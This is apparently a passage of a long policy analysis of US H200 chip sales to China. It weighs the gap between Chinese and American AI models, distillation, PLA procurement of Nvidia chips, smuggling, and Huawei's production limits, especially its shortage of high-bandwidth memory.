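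DeepSeek has done more to prepare its models for Chinese hardware. It tested a central piece of V4's software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but publicly released only the Nvidia version. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training of V4 models on a large Huawei system. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens in pre-training, and it usually needs much less computing power than pre-training. Huxiu also cites a report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. This evidence suggests that Huawei's chips are becoming useful for more than inference, but it doesn't establish which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4.

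### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It tested the model on nine benchmarks and combined the results using a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

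DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, based on reasoning tests. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On CAISI's private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, while the two were much closer on several public tests. Developers can prepare for public tests, so private ones are usually a better guide. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so some readers may want confirmation from another source.

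Epoch AI, whose figures are close to CAISI's, estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. For the first months of 2026, it compared open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones. It found an average gap of four months, or eight points on its index. Gaining eight points normally takes about seven months, so the frontier was probably moving unusually fast. In such a period, a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Percentages can also mislead. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, which sounds like near parity.

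Kimi K3 then seemed to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the testing site Arena at designing web pages and other user interfaces. Analysts cited in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks. A week after its release, American and British government testers published a weaker result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked the model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

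No broad index seems to have a figure for the gap in late 2026. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October. Huxiu describes that as very close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but it is the developer's own result on one test. The best overall estimate of the gap is still CAISI's eight months, from May, and later Chinese models may have narrowed it.

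These measurements don't fit well with the argument that advantages compound. If the American lead in chips were compounding, the gap between models should have widened since 2023, and it hasn't clearly done so. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute thinks the gap for open models has shrunk to between four and seven months, from between six and ten in early 2025. Compounding may show up first in revenue and the number of customers, which none of these tests measure, or other advantages may be helping Chinese companies keep up.

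### Efficient methods

The most obvious way for Chinese companies to make up for having fewer chips is efficiency, and the gains have been large. Two and a half years of better methods let Kimi K2 Thinking score 19 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the original GPT-4 from 2023, with a fifth of the computing power in training. A company with few chips can therefore match the best models of two years ago. Matching today's best models this way is harder, because American companies can use efficient methods too, including the many that DeepSeek publishes. If the United States has ten times as many chips as China and both countries double what each chip can do, the United States still has ten times as much computing power.

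Efficiency can also make each extra chip more valuable. When handling a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs only 27 percent as many operations per new token as V3.2, so where processing power is the limit, one chip can produce about 3.7 times as many tokens. A company then earns more per chip unless the price per token falls by more than 73 percent. By comparison, Moonshot cut its price by about a third in October.

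Whether the price rises or falls depends on how much more people use the models. Huxiu cites a Chinese government-backed institute's estimate that China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, almost four times as many as six months earlier. AI agents account for much of the growth, since a single instruction to an agent can use millions of tokens. DeepSeek presents V4's efficiency as a way to make longer tasks practical, so it expects to use at least some of the savings for more computation. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) cites analysts who expect demand for computing power to keep rising after Kimi K3. The sharp rise in Chinese rents for H100 servers between June and November fits that view, although tighter supply could also explain it.

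Some of DeepSeek's methods make the H200 in particular more attractive. V4's software lets chips exchange data while they calculate, which made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in most of DeepSeek's tests. This overlap makes slow connections matter less, so the limit becomes calculation speed, which is the H200's main advantage over the H20.

### Learning from American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a more capable one. It can save a developer much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. K3 came close to the leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power, as Yu (2026) notes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute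 puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, and distillation would help explain how.

Distillation of Fable 5 probably can't explain all of K3's performance. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to learn from it. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, like K3, would have been mostly trained before Fable 5 came out. Moonshot could have learned from older American models for longer, and Kratsios alleged distillation of American models more generally. But the company still needed a large number of chips to train K3 and more to run it for users.

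A distilled model may also copy only part of what its teacher can do. American companies block the public versions of their models from helping with serious cyberattacks, so a student would see few examples of that work. The Decoder suggests that K3's poor results on exploits fit the allegations for a similar reason. Distillation also works only if American companies fail to stop it. If Z.ai's delay is typical, they are getting better at blocking it. Chinese developers will then have to replace some of the borrowed answers with their own training and experiments, which would make each chip matter more to them.

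### Why a small gap doesn't settle the dispute

Supporters of the sales can point to a gap of a few months between American and Chinese models as a sign that the controls failed, while opponents can reply that the gap exists only because of the controls. Testing either claim would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited access to American chips, which nobody has been able to observe.

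The gap is even harder to interpret because it is unclear which chips Moonshot used to train K3. If Kratsios is right about the GB300s, K3 shows what Chinese engineers can do with the chips the controls were meant to deny them. That would mean enforcement failed, and it would also support the opponents' view that computing power matters. If Moonshot used weaker chips instead, K3's success would be better evidence that good methods can make up for them. A large gap would also be ambiguous, since worse data or a weaker research team could cause it.

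Moonshot may provide a better test in 2027. If it loses most of its overseas chips and its next major model takes a year, that would be fairly strong evidence that computing power limits how quickly Chinese companies can develop models, especially if those with more chips of their own kept to their schedules. If Moonshot still releases a competitive model within six months, the case for restricting chips would look weaker. The test would be imperfect because American companies are also tightening their defences against distillation, which could slow Moonshot too.

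## Military use and control over who gets the chips

Opponents of the sales argue that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would use American chips itself and would also benefit from the better models Chinese companies could train on them. A few hundred chips could be enough for the PLA's own projects, while training better civilian models takes hundreds of thousands.

### Nvidia chips in procurement records

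The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and several groups have searched them for American chips. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Its report, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), found that more than 540 of them name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA, and one cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run a password-cracking program.

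The announcement doesn't prove that the PLA received all these chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records don't show whether restricted chips reached the military. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* reports that some requests date from before the United States restricted the chips.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick similarly report that CSET's research found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI hardware made between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research on infrared and electromagnetic modeling. McFaul and Bresnick support tighter restrictions, but say they cannot tell from these documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

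The clearest case of an actual purchase involves Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches missiles and military aircraft. The United States put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2001. Baptista (2026) reports in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that the university bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026. They were for its management school, which is less of a concern than other parts of the university. But its cybersecurity school had rented H200 servers in January. The rented chips can't have come from the licensed sales, which had not yet begun. The October chips could have, but the records contain little information about where the supplier got them.

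### Whether the military could manage without them

Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Their argument is plausible because the United States could cut off the supply in a war, and Chinese officials have warned of hidden functions in Nvidia's chips.

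The records partly support them. Many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick read require Chinese technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analyzed several hundred tenders from 2025 and told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware. But when Reuters searched two years of patent applications from military and defence-linked universities, it found 35 that mentioned the A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Some of this difference may reflect older equipment the researchers already had.

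The danger of relying on American chips also depends on how the military uses them. A command system that needs a steady supply of American chips would be vulnerable in a war, but a model trained on them keeps working if the supply stops. The PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering said in a 2025 patent application that it had used A100s to train a system for detecting targets in remote-sensing images. Huang's argument therefore applies better to equipment in the field than to research.

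Rizzo also said that China had "millions to spare", which is hard to believe given Huawei's limited output and the shortage of good chips at Chinese AI companies. But the known military orders are tiny compared with even Huawei's output, so the PLA could probably manage with Chinese chips if Beijing gave it priority, though it might work more slowly. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research center at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia's chips because Chinese ones lagged behind, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

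### Military use of civilian models

The PLA buys much of its AI from civilian suppliers. CSET found 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organizations from 2023 and 2024. The military also wants language models. McFaul and Bresnick describe a unit that asked for a system using a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for systems to control groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks and produce propaganda. Reuters found DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen in one.

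American chips contributed to some of these models, including DeepSeek's V3. In January 2026, Representative Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that documents given to the House Select Committee on China (2026) showed Nvidia had provided technical support for a DeepSeek model that the PLA later used. According to Reuters, he also wrote that there had been no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped in 2024. Even an honest and thorough check of DeepSeek as a customer might therefore have found nothing wrong. The PLA can also use DeepSeek's published models without the company's help.

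A senior State Department official said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services and was sharing user data with the surveillance authorities. The official also said that procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*. Reuters could not verify those records, and a mention could mean only that a contractor planned to install DeepSeek's free model. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices or respond to a later request from Reuters for comment on military uses of AI.

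In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of supporting Chinese military operations against American targets and giving customer data to the PLA. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called the article's assertions "completely false", according to TRT World.

In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. Tang (2026) reports in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* that the Pentagon cited Alibaba's alleged ties to the commission that supervises state-owned companies and to the industry ministry. Alibaba denied any relationship with the commission. It said that every company in China must follow the ministry's rules, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate". Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that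 a judge blocked some restrictions connected with Alibaba's lobbyists in October, but the company remained on the list.

Even if the Pentagon is right about these ties, they don't show that the PLA uses Alibaba's chips. Unlike the Entity List, this list restricts Pentagon contracts with Alibaba but does not itself prevent Nvidia from selling chips to the company.

### How many chips military work needs

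Most of the requests and purchases described in detail are small:

| Organization | Date | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| PLA research laboratory | May 2025 | 16 H100s requested |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | January 2026 | Two rental contracts for servers with eight H200s each |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | April 2026 | At least 24 A100s rented |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | October 2026 | Two H200s bought |

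The largest contract WireScreen found was much bigger, at 396 million yuan (about $55 million). The National University of Defense Technology awarded it for a cluster of 474 computers. If each computer had eight AI chips, the cluster would have about 3,800. The price of about $116,000 per computer seems low for eight advanced chips, so the real number may be smaller. Even 3,800 would be less than 1 percent of the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

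Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, which would take up 800 GB at four bits each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, so one server could run the model for a small group of users. Training the model took roughly 8 million chip-hours by the estimate given earlier, or about 114 years on the same server.

A military laboratory that needs only eight chips can get them under a cap of several hundred thousand, or even under a ban if smugglers can still bring in thousands. The number of chips sold to China therefore affects the PLA mainly through the models that Chinese companies train. McFaul and Bresnick argue for restrictions on the grounds that slower progress at China's leading AI companies would also slow the military.

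They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is unclear. Older models can already handle much of the translation and paperwork in the military requests. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use models with 70 billion and 32 billion weights, far smaller than DeepSeek's largest. If the PLA takes years to bring a new system into service, it may hardly notice whether Chinese models are eight or twelve months behind American ones.

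Cyberattacks are a likely exception, because defenders keep fixing known flaws and the newest model may be the first to exploit others. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in the government tests described earlier, and more computing power might help Chinese companies catch up. The PLA would also need many more chips if it ran large numbers of AI agents or trained its own leading model, but none of these studies found evidence of military purchases on that scale.

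### Checking users after delivery

The January rule excludes military users, but enforcing that depends largely on information from the Chinese buyer. American officials can't inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's cooperation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small staff for the number of companies it oversees. An inspector could count the chips, but the count would not show who had used them.

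Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that export controls assume governments can verify who uses a chip after its sale, but do not provide a way to do so. The paper assesses several methods that could help:

| Method | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Feasible soon | A customer can divide work among several companies |
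| Software that recognizes AI training | 95 percent accurate in tests | No systematic tests against users who disguise their work |
| Meters built into chips | Up to four years of development, then four more to spread | No working prototypes |

The methods that are ready or nearly ready depend on the data centre's cooperation. A Chinese cloud company might refuse to give the US government its customer records, or Beijing might forbid it to do so. Detecting AI training also wouldn't show whether the model was for an army or an online shop. Meters might eventually do more, but they would come too late for the H200s already delivered.

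The location checks that Congress has considered would do little about rentals, because the chip stays at the approved address while its users change. WireScreen describes a 20-million-yuan contract under which a Chinese cloud company provides computing time to the PLA's logistics force. Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200 rentals cost about 63,000 yuan a month each. If each rental covered one server, the university paid about the ordinary rent for an H100 server near Beijing in June 2026. At that rate, the logistics force's contract would pay for about 26 servers for a year.

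The American government has more influence over companies that want further deliveries. In August 2026, for example, ByteDance was still waiting for most of the chips the US had allowed it to buy, so it had a strong reason not to get caught breaking the conditions. A small reseller with no licence has much less to lose. But established suppliers may also serve restricted customers. Since 2022, at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids to supply blacklisted institutions with military ties, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. The records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

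Chips could also move from China to Russia or Iran. CNBC reported that 87 percent of the semiconductors entering Russia in the last quarter of 2022 came through China, including Hong Kong. That figure covers all kinds of semiconductors, so it is weak evidence of how many AI chips would follow the same route. Some Russian companies reportedly had access to H200s by late 2025, before the United States had licensed any for China. While prices in China remain high, Chinese owners have little reason to send many chips abroad. Renting computing power to Russian or Iranian users is a more immediate concern, because no chip has to cross a border.

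### Whether legal sales would reduce smuggling

The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The larger totals from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI, given earlier, cover several years. Nobody can observe the trade directly, but parts of it are open. The South China Morning Post's *China acquired US-restricted Nvidia AI chips* explains that buying and selling these chips is legal in mainland China.

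Chinese buyers name restricted chips in public documents. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (Baptista, 2026) describes a review of more than 150 documents that found $3.2 billion worth of projects built around restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes buildings, power systems and unfinished projects, so it can't be converted into a number of chips.

Prosecutors have brought cases over only a small part of the estimated trade. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in which a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, or less than 1 percent of Epoch's estimate. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in a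 case involving about $2.5 billion of servers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, has also come under scrutiny and denies illegally diverting any to China.

Legal sales should reduce smuggling somewhat, because a company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to pay a smuggler. Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 for each H200, roughly twice what Nvidia probably charges. But blacklisted institutions can't get licences, and companies that want Blackwell chips can't legally import them. Smugglers would keep both groups as customers even if every approved company could buy all the H200s it wanted.

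The high price also gives licensed buyers a reason to resell. A company that paid $30,000 for an H200 and another $7,500 in import duty could make $24,000 by selling it at the university's price. Small legal sales would reduce this profit only slightly. Sales large enough to eliminate it would put many H200 smugglers out of business, but would also make H200s cheaper and easier to find for military-linked buyers inside China. The 2026 deliveries were too small to test either effect.

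## Whether sales slow the growth of China's own chip industry

Supporters argue that each H200 sold in China takes a sale from Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker. Lost sales leave those companies with less money for research and less practice at making chips. Engineers learn what causes defects by making chips, and a factory's output improves as they fix them. ITIF says that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor and pushing customers who would have preferred American chips to help develop Chinese ones.

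Opponents such as IFP reply that imports would mostly add to China's supply, because Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand.

### When an import replaces a Chinese chip

Both arguments are sound, but they apply under different market conditions. Imported chips take sales from Chinese factories that have spare capacity and lack customers. When demand exceeds what the factories can make, the factories sell their full output either way, so imports add to the total supply.

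Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power in a year, and buy American chips first whenever they can:

| What Chinese chipmakers lack | Most they can make | Imports | Chinese chips sold | China's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 120 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Customers | 120 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Capacity | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Capacity | 40 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Capacity | 40 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

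If Chinese chipmakers are short of customers, they lose 30 units of sales when China imports 30 units, and Chinese AI companies get nothing they couldn't have bought at home. But if the chipmakers can make only 40 of the 100 units demanded, they lose no sales to the same imports, which raise China's computing power by three-quarters. In that case, imports displace Chinese chips only when they exceed the 60 units of unmet demand. If China imports 80 units, 60 are extra and 20 displace Chinese chips.

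An H200 sold to China therefore adds to the country's computing power only to the extent that it doesn't take business from Huawei.

The example leaves out prices and future investment. A chipmaker with full factories might still earn less per chip if imports eased the shortage. It might also build fewer factories if it expected to compete with Nvidia in a few years. Imports could therefore slow the industry's growth in the long run, as supporters argue, even if they don't reduce Chinese chipmakers' sales this year. This assumes that investment in Chinese factories depends on profits.

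### Output and market share in 2026

In December 2025, McGuire published two forecasts of Huawei's production, a median one based on the higher public estimates and a deliberately generous one with twice as many chips. Epoch AI has since made its own estimates:

| | McGuire, median | McGuire, high | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
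| Share of Nvidia's computing power, 2026 | Under 3% | About 4% | Just under 4% |

Huawei's 2025 output exceeded McGuire's median forecast and matched the scenario he had considered very aggressive. It was also four times the US government's estimate. But his main conclusion still holds, because even that scenario put Huawei's output at a tiny fraction of Nvidia's.

Huawei's shipments also grew rapidly in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China from January to June, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach Epoch's estimate for the year. Its own plan for the whole year was much lower. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that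 Huawei was aiming for up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Its recent chips use two dies each, so that would be up to about 800,000 chips.

Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. IDC puts Alibaba's T-Head at 7 percent of the market, Cambricon at 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin at 4 percent and Hygon at 3 percent. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent to 678,000, or 34 percent of the market. Before the controls it had about 95 percent, according to Jensen Huang in the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

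These figures fit ITIF's prediction that Chinese companies would gain customers when Nvidia couldn't supply them, but they don't show that Chinese companies made up for all of Nvidia's lost shipments. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Smaller companies may have supplied enough chips to make up the difference in number, but their chips are mostly weaker.

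Market shares are also uncertain. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC doesn't say which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent, or whether they include the banned B200 and B300. Hardly any H200s had arrived by June. Huang has said that Nvidia's share fell to zero, and Huawei's Eric Xu claimed in September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huang may be counting only sales of advanced chips that Nvidia makes itself, while IDC may include chips that reached China through other companies. All the sources agree that Nvidia has lost much of the market. But Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reports that Nvidia remained ahead in the most demanding work.

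### What limits Chinese production

Huawei designs its AI chips but depends on other companies to make most of the parts. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, prints the circuits. American and allied export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

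The Asia Society, a New York research and cultural organization, cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, and that its yield, the share of dies that work, is about one-third of TSMC's. According to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Huawei also waits about eight months for a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC.

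Low yields hurt large chips most, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent. If defects are spread evenly, the yield of a larger die is

0.7^(area ÷ 137)

The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, so its yield by this formula would be 18 percent. Huawei shrank the dies in its next chip, the Ascend 950, to about 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield to 35 percent. More dies also fit on each wafer, the silicon disc that factories cut into dies. Together, the higher yield and the extra dies per wafer would give Huawei more than three times as many working dies from the same silicon. SMIC's real yields may differ, but the example helps explain why Huawei's 2026 chip has less processing power than its 2025 one. McGuire saw the decline as a possible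 sign that SMIC was struggling. SMIC probably was struggling, but smaller dies were also a sensible way to get more computing power out of a poor manufacturing process.

However, high-bandwidth memory has replaced SMIC's capacity as the main limit on Ascend production, according to SemiAnalysis's view relayed in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's advanced factories would process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. The factories also make phone processors and chips for Huawei's competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon alone wanted enough capacity for 500,000 AI chips that year. Even so, SemiAnalysis thought part of SMIC's capacity would be enough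 for millions of Ascends, according to The Decoder.

Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks by then. Epoch matched Huawei's 2026 chips to the memory available for each:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
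|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory of a cheaper type |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 percent of these chips use Chinese HBM, and the true share may be lower. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. If it does, Huawei could have trouble repeating its 2026 output, let alone increasing it.

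Market reports also suggest a shortage of HBM. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report from *The Information* that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory and told some that its next flagship will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix stacks. Smugglers reportedly attach HBM to nearly worthless processors, which makes it legal to export, and workshops in China then melt the solder to remove it. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the six stacks in an H200 would be worth about $24,000 in Shenzhen, almost as much as Nvidia charges for the whole chip. The price comes from one anonymous broker, and nobody knows how much memory enters China this way.

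Huawei's own prices are better evidence of demand for Chinese chips. In September it was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent, and two smaller companies made similar increases. By then the 910C had sold out (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026). These companies could pass on the higher cost of memory, which chipmakers that lacked customers would have had to absorb.

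China was therefore far short of capacity in 2026. Epoch puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, about 80 percent of Chinese production, which implies a total of about 1.1 million. The consultant quoted earlier thought that Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million GPUs. If the consultant meant chips about as powerful as an H100, China could have imported 2.9 million H200s before Chinese chipmakers lost any sales overall. Some chipmakers would have lost customers sooner in inference, where Chinese chips compete best, but other customers could have bought those chips.

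Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) cites a forecast from the brokerage Bernstein that Chinese capacity will exceed demand by 2028. Epoch expects the leading Chinese memory company, CXMT, to more than triple its HBM capacity between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Even then, Huawei could make only about one million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese memory, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got at home, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach 11 percent. Epoch's forecast is more convincing because it counts the memory that each chip needs, and because demand for computing power in China is growing very fast. If Bernstein turns out to be right, supporters of the sales will have a much better argument in 2028 than in 2026, though by then it would probably be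 about selling Blackwell chips.

### The H200 against Huawei's chips

If Chinese factories did have capacity to spare, the effect of American sales would depend on how many customers preferred the American chip. The H200 is better than anything Huawei sold in 2026:

| Chip | On sale | Processing power, H200 = 1 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2024 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
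| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

Processing power here is measured with 8-bit numbers, except for the 910C, which can't calculate directly with them and is measured with 16-bit numbers. The 950 can also use 4-bit numbers, with which it does about as many operations per second as the H200 does with 8-bit ones. The H200 would lose some of its advantage if Chinese developers learned to work with 4-bit numbers.

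The gap is probably wider in use, judging by the DeepSeek finding that a 910C does 60 percent as much work as an H100. McGuire reports this finding second-hand and gives no details of the test. He also names the comparison chip as the H100 in one place and the H200 in another, though the mistake matters little for work that depends on processing power.

Huawei's price increases have also made the H200 better value. At $30,000 plus a 25 percent import duty, an H200 would cost $37,500, about the same as a 950DT, but it has twice the 8-bit processing power and 20 percent more memory bandwidth. Most companies with a free choice would take the H200. ITIF is therefore right that Nvidia could win customers from Huawei, but only if Huawei had enough chips to supply those customers.

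Huawei plans to double its chips' performance twice, with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. The 960 would roughly match Nvidia's H200, and the 970 would approach the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each package. A larger package has more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good dies and memory. Huawei may well succeed, but its plan would use more of the components its suppliers find hardest to make.

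### Linking weaker chips together

ITIF thinks critics make too much of comparisons between single chips. Huawei sells large systems of chips linked by fast connections, and it designs the connections, optics and software to make up for weak processors. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs and competes with Nvidia racks of 72 Blackwell chips. By the figures in the table, the CloudMatrix has as much processing power as about 290 H200s. A rack of 72 B300s equals about 160 H200s at 8 bits. Huawei's system is more powerful, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

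The difference is greater in Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950. ITIF says it will have 6.7 times the processing power of the Nvidia system due in the same year. It uses 8,192 chips to do this, 114 times as many as the 72 packaged chips in Nvidia's system.

Linking so many chips also makes communication harder. All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at once. Epoch explains that Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so it connects 64 within each rack, 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and eight groups into the full system. Data travelling between distant chips has to share connections with other traffic. This design suits some large mixture-of-experts models, whose parts exchange many very small messages, and Chinese companies use such models widely. It would work less well if large amounts of data had to cross the whole system. Huawei has not published measurements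 showing how often this happens.

McGuire answers that Huawei can't build many of these systems. Even on his high forecast, Huawei would have enough chips for fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 Atlas 950s by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks. Counting systems exaggerates Nvidia's lead, because one Atlas 950 contains as many chips as 114 Nvidia racks. Measured in processing power, all the Huawei systems would equal about 4 million H200s. The Nvidia racks would equal 49 million, about 12 times as many, if they contained only B300s, and more if some contained Rubin chips.

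Large systems let Huawei serve customers who need more computing power than one Ascend chip can provide. They don't ease the memory shortage, since Huawei builds them from the same chips. All the 950DTs in Epoch's estimate for 2026 would fill 39 Atlas 950s. ITIF's point is a good reason to take Huawei seriously as a competitor, but it doesn't show that Huawei has spare capacity for American sales to displace.

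### What Beijing would do anyway

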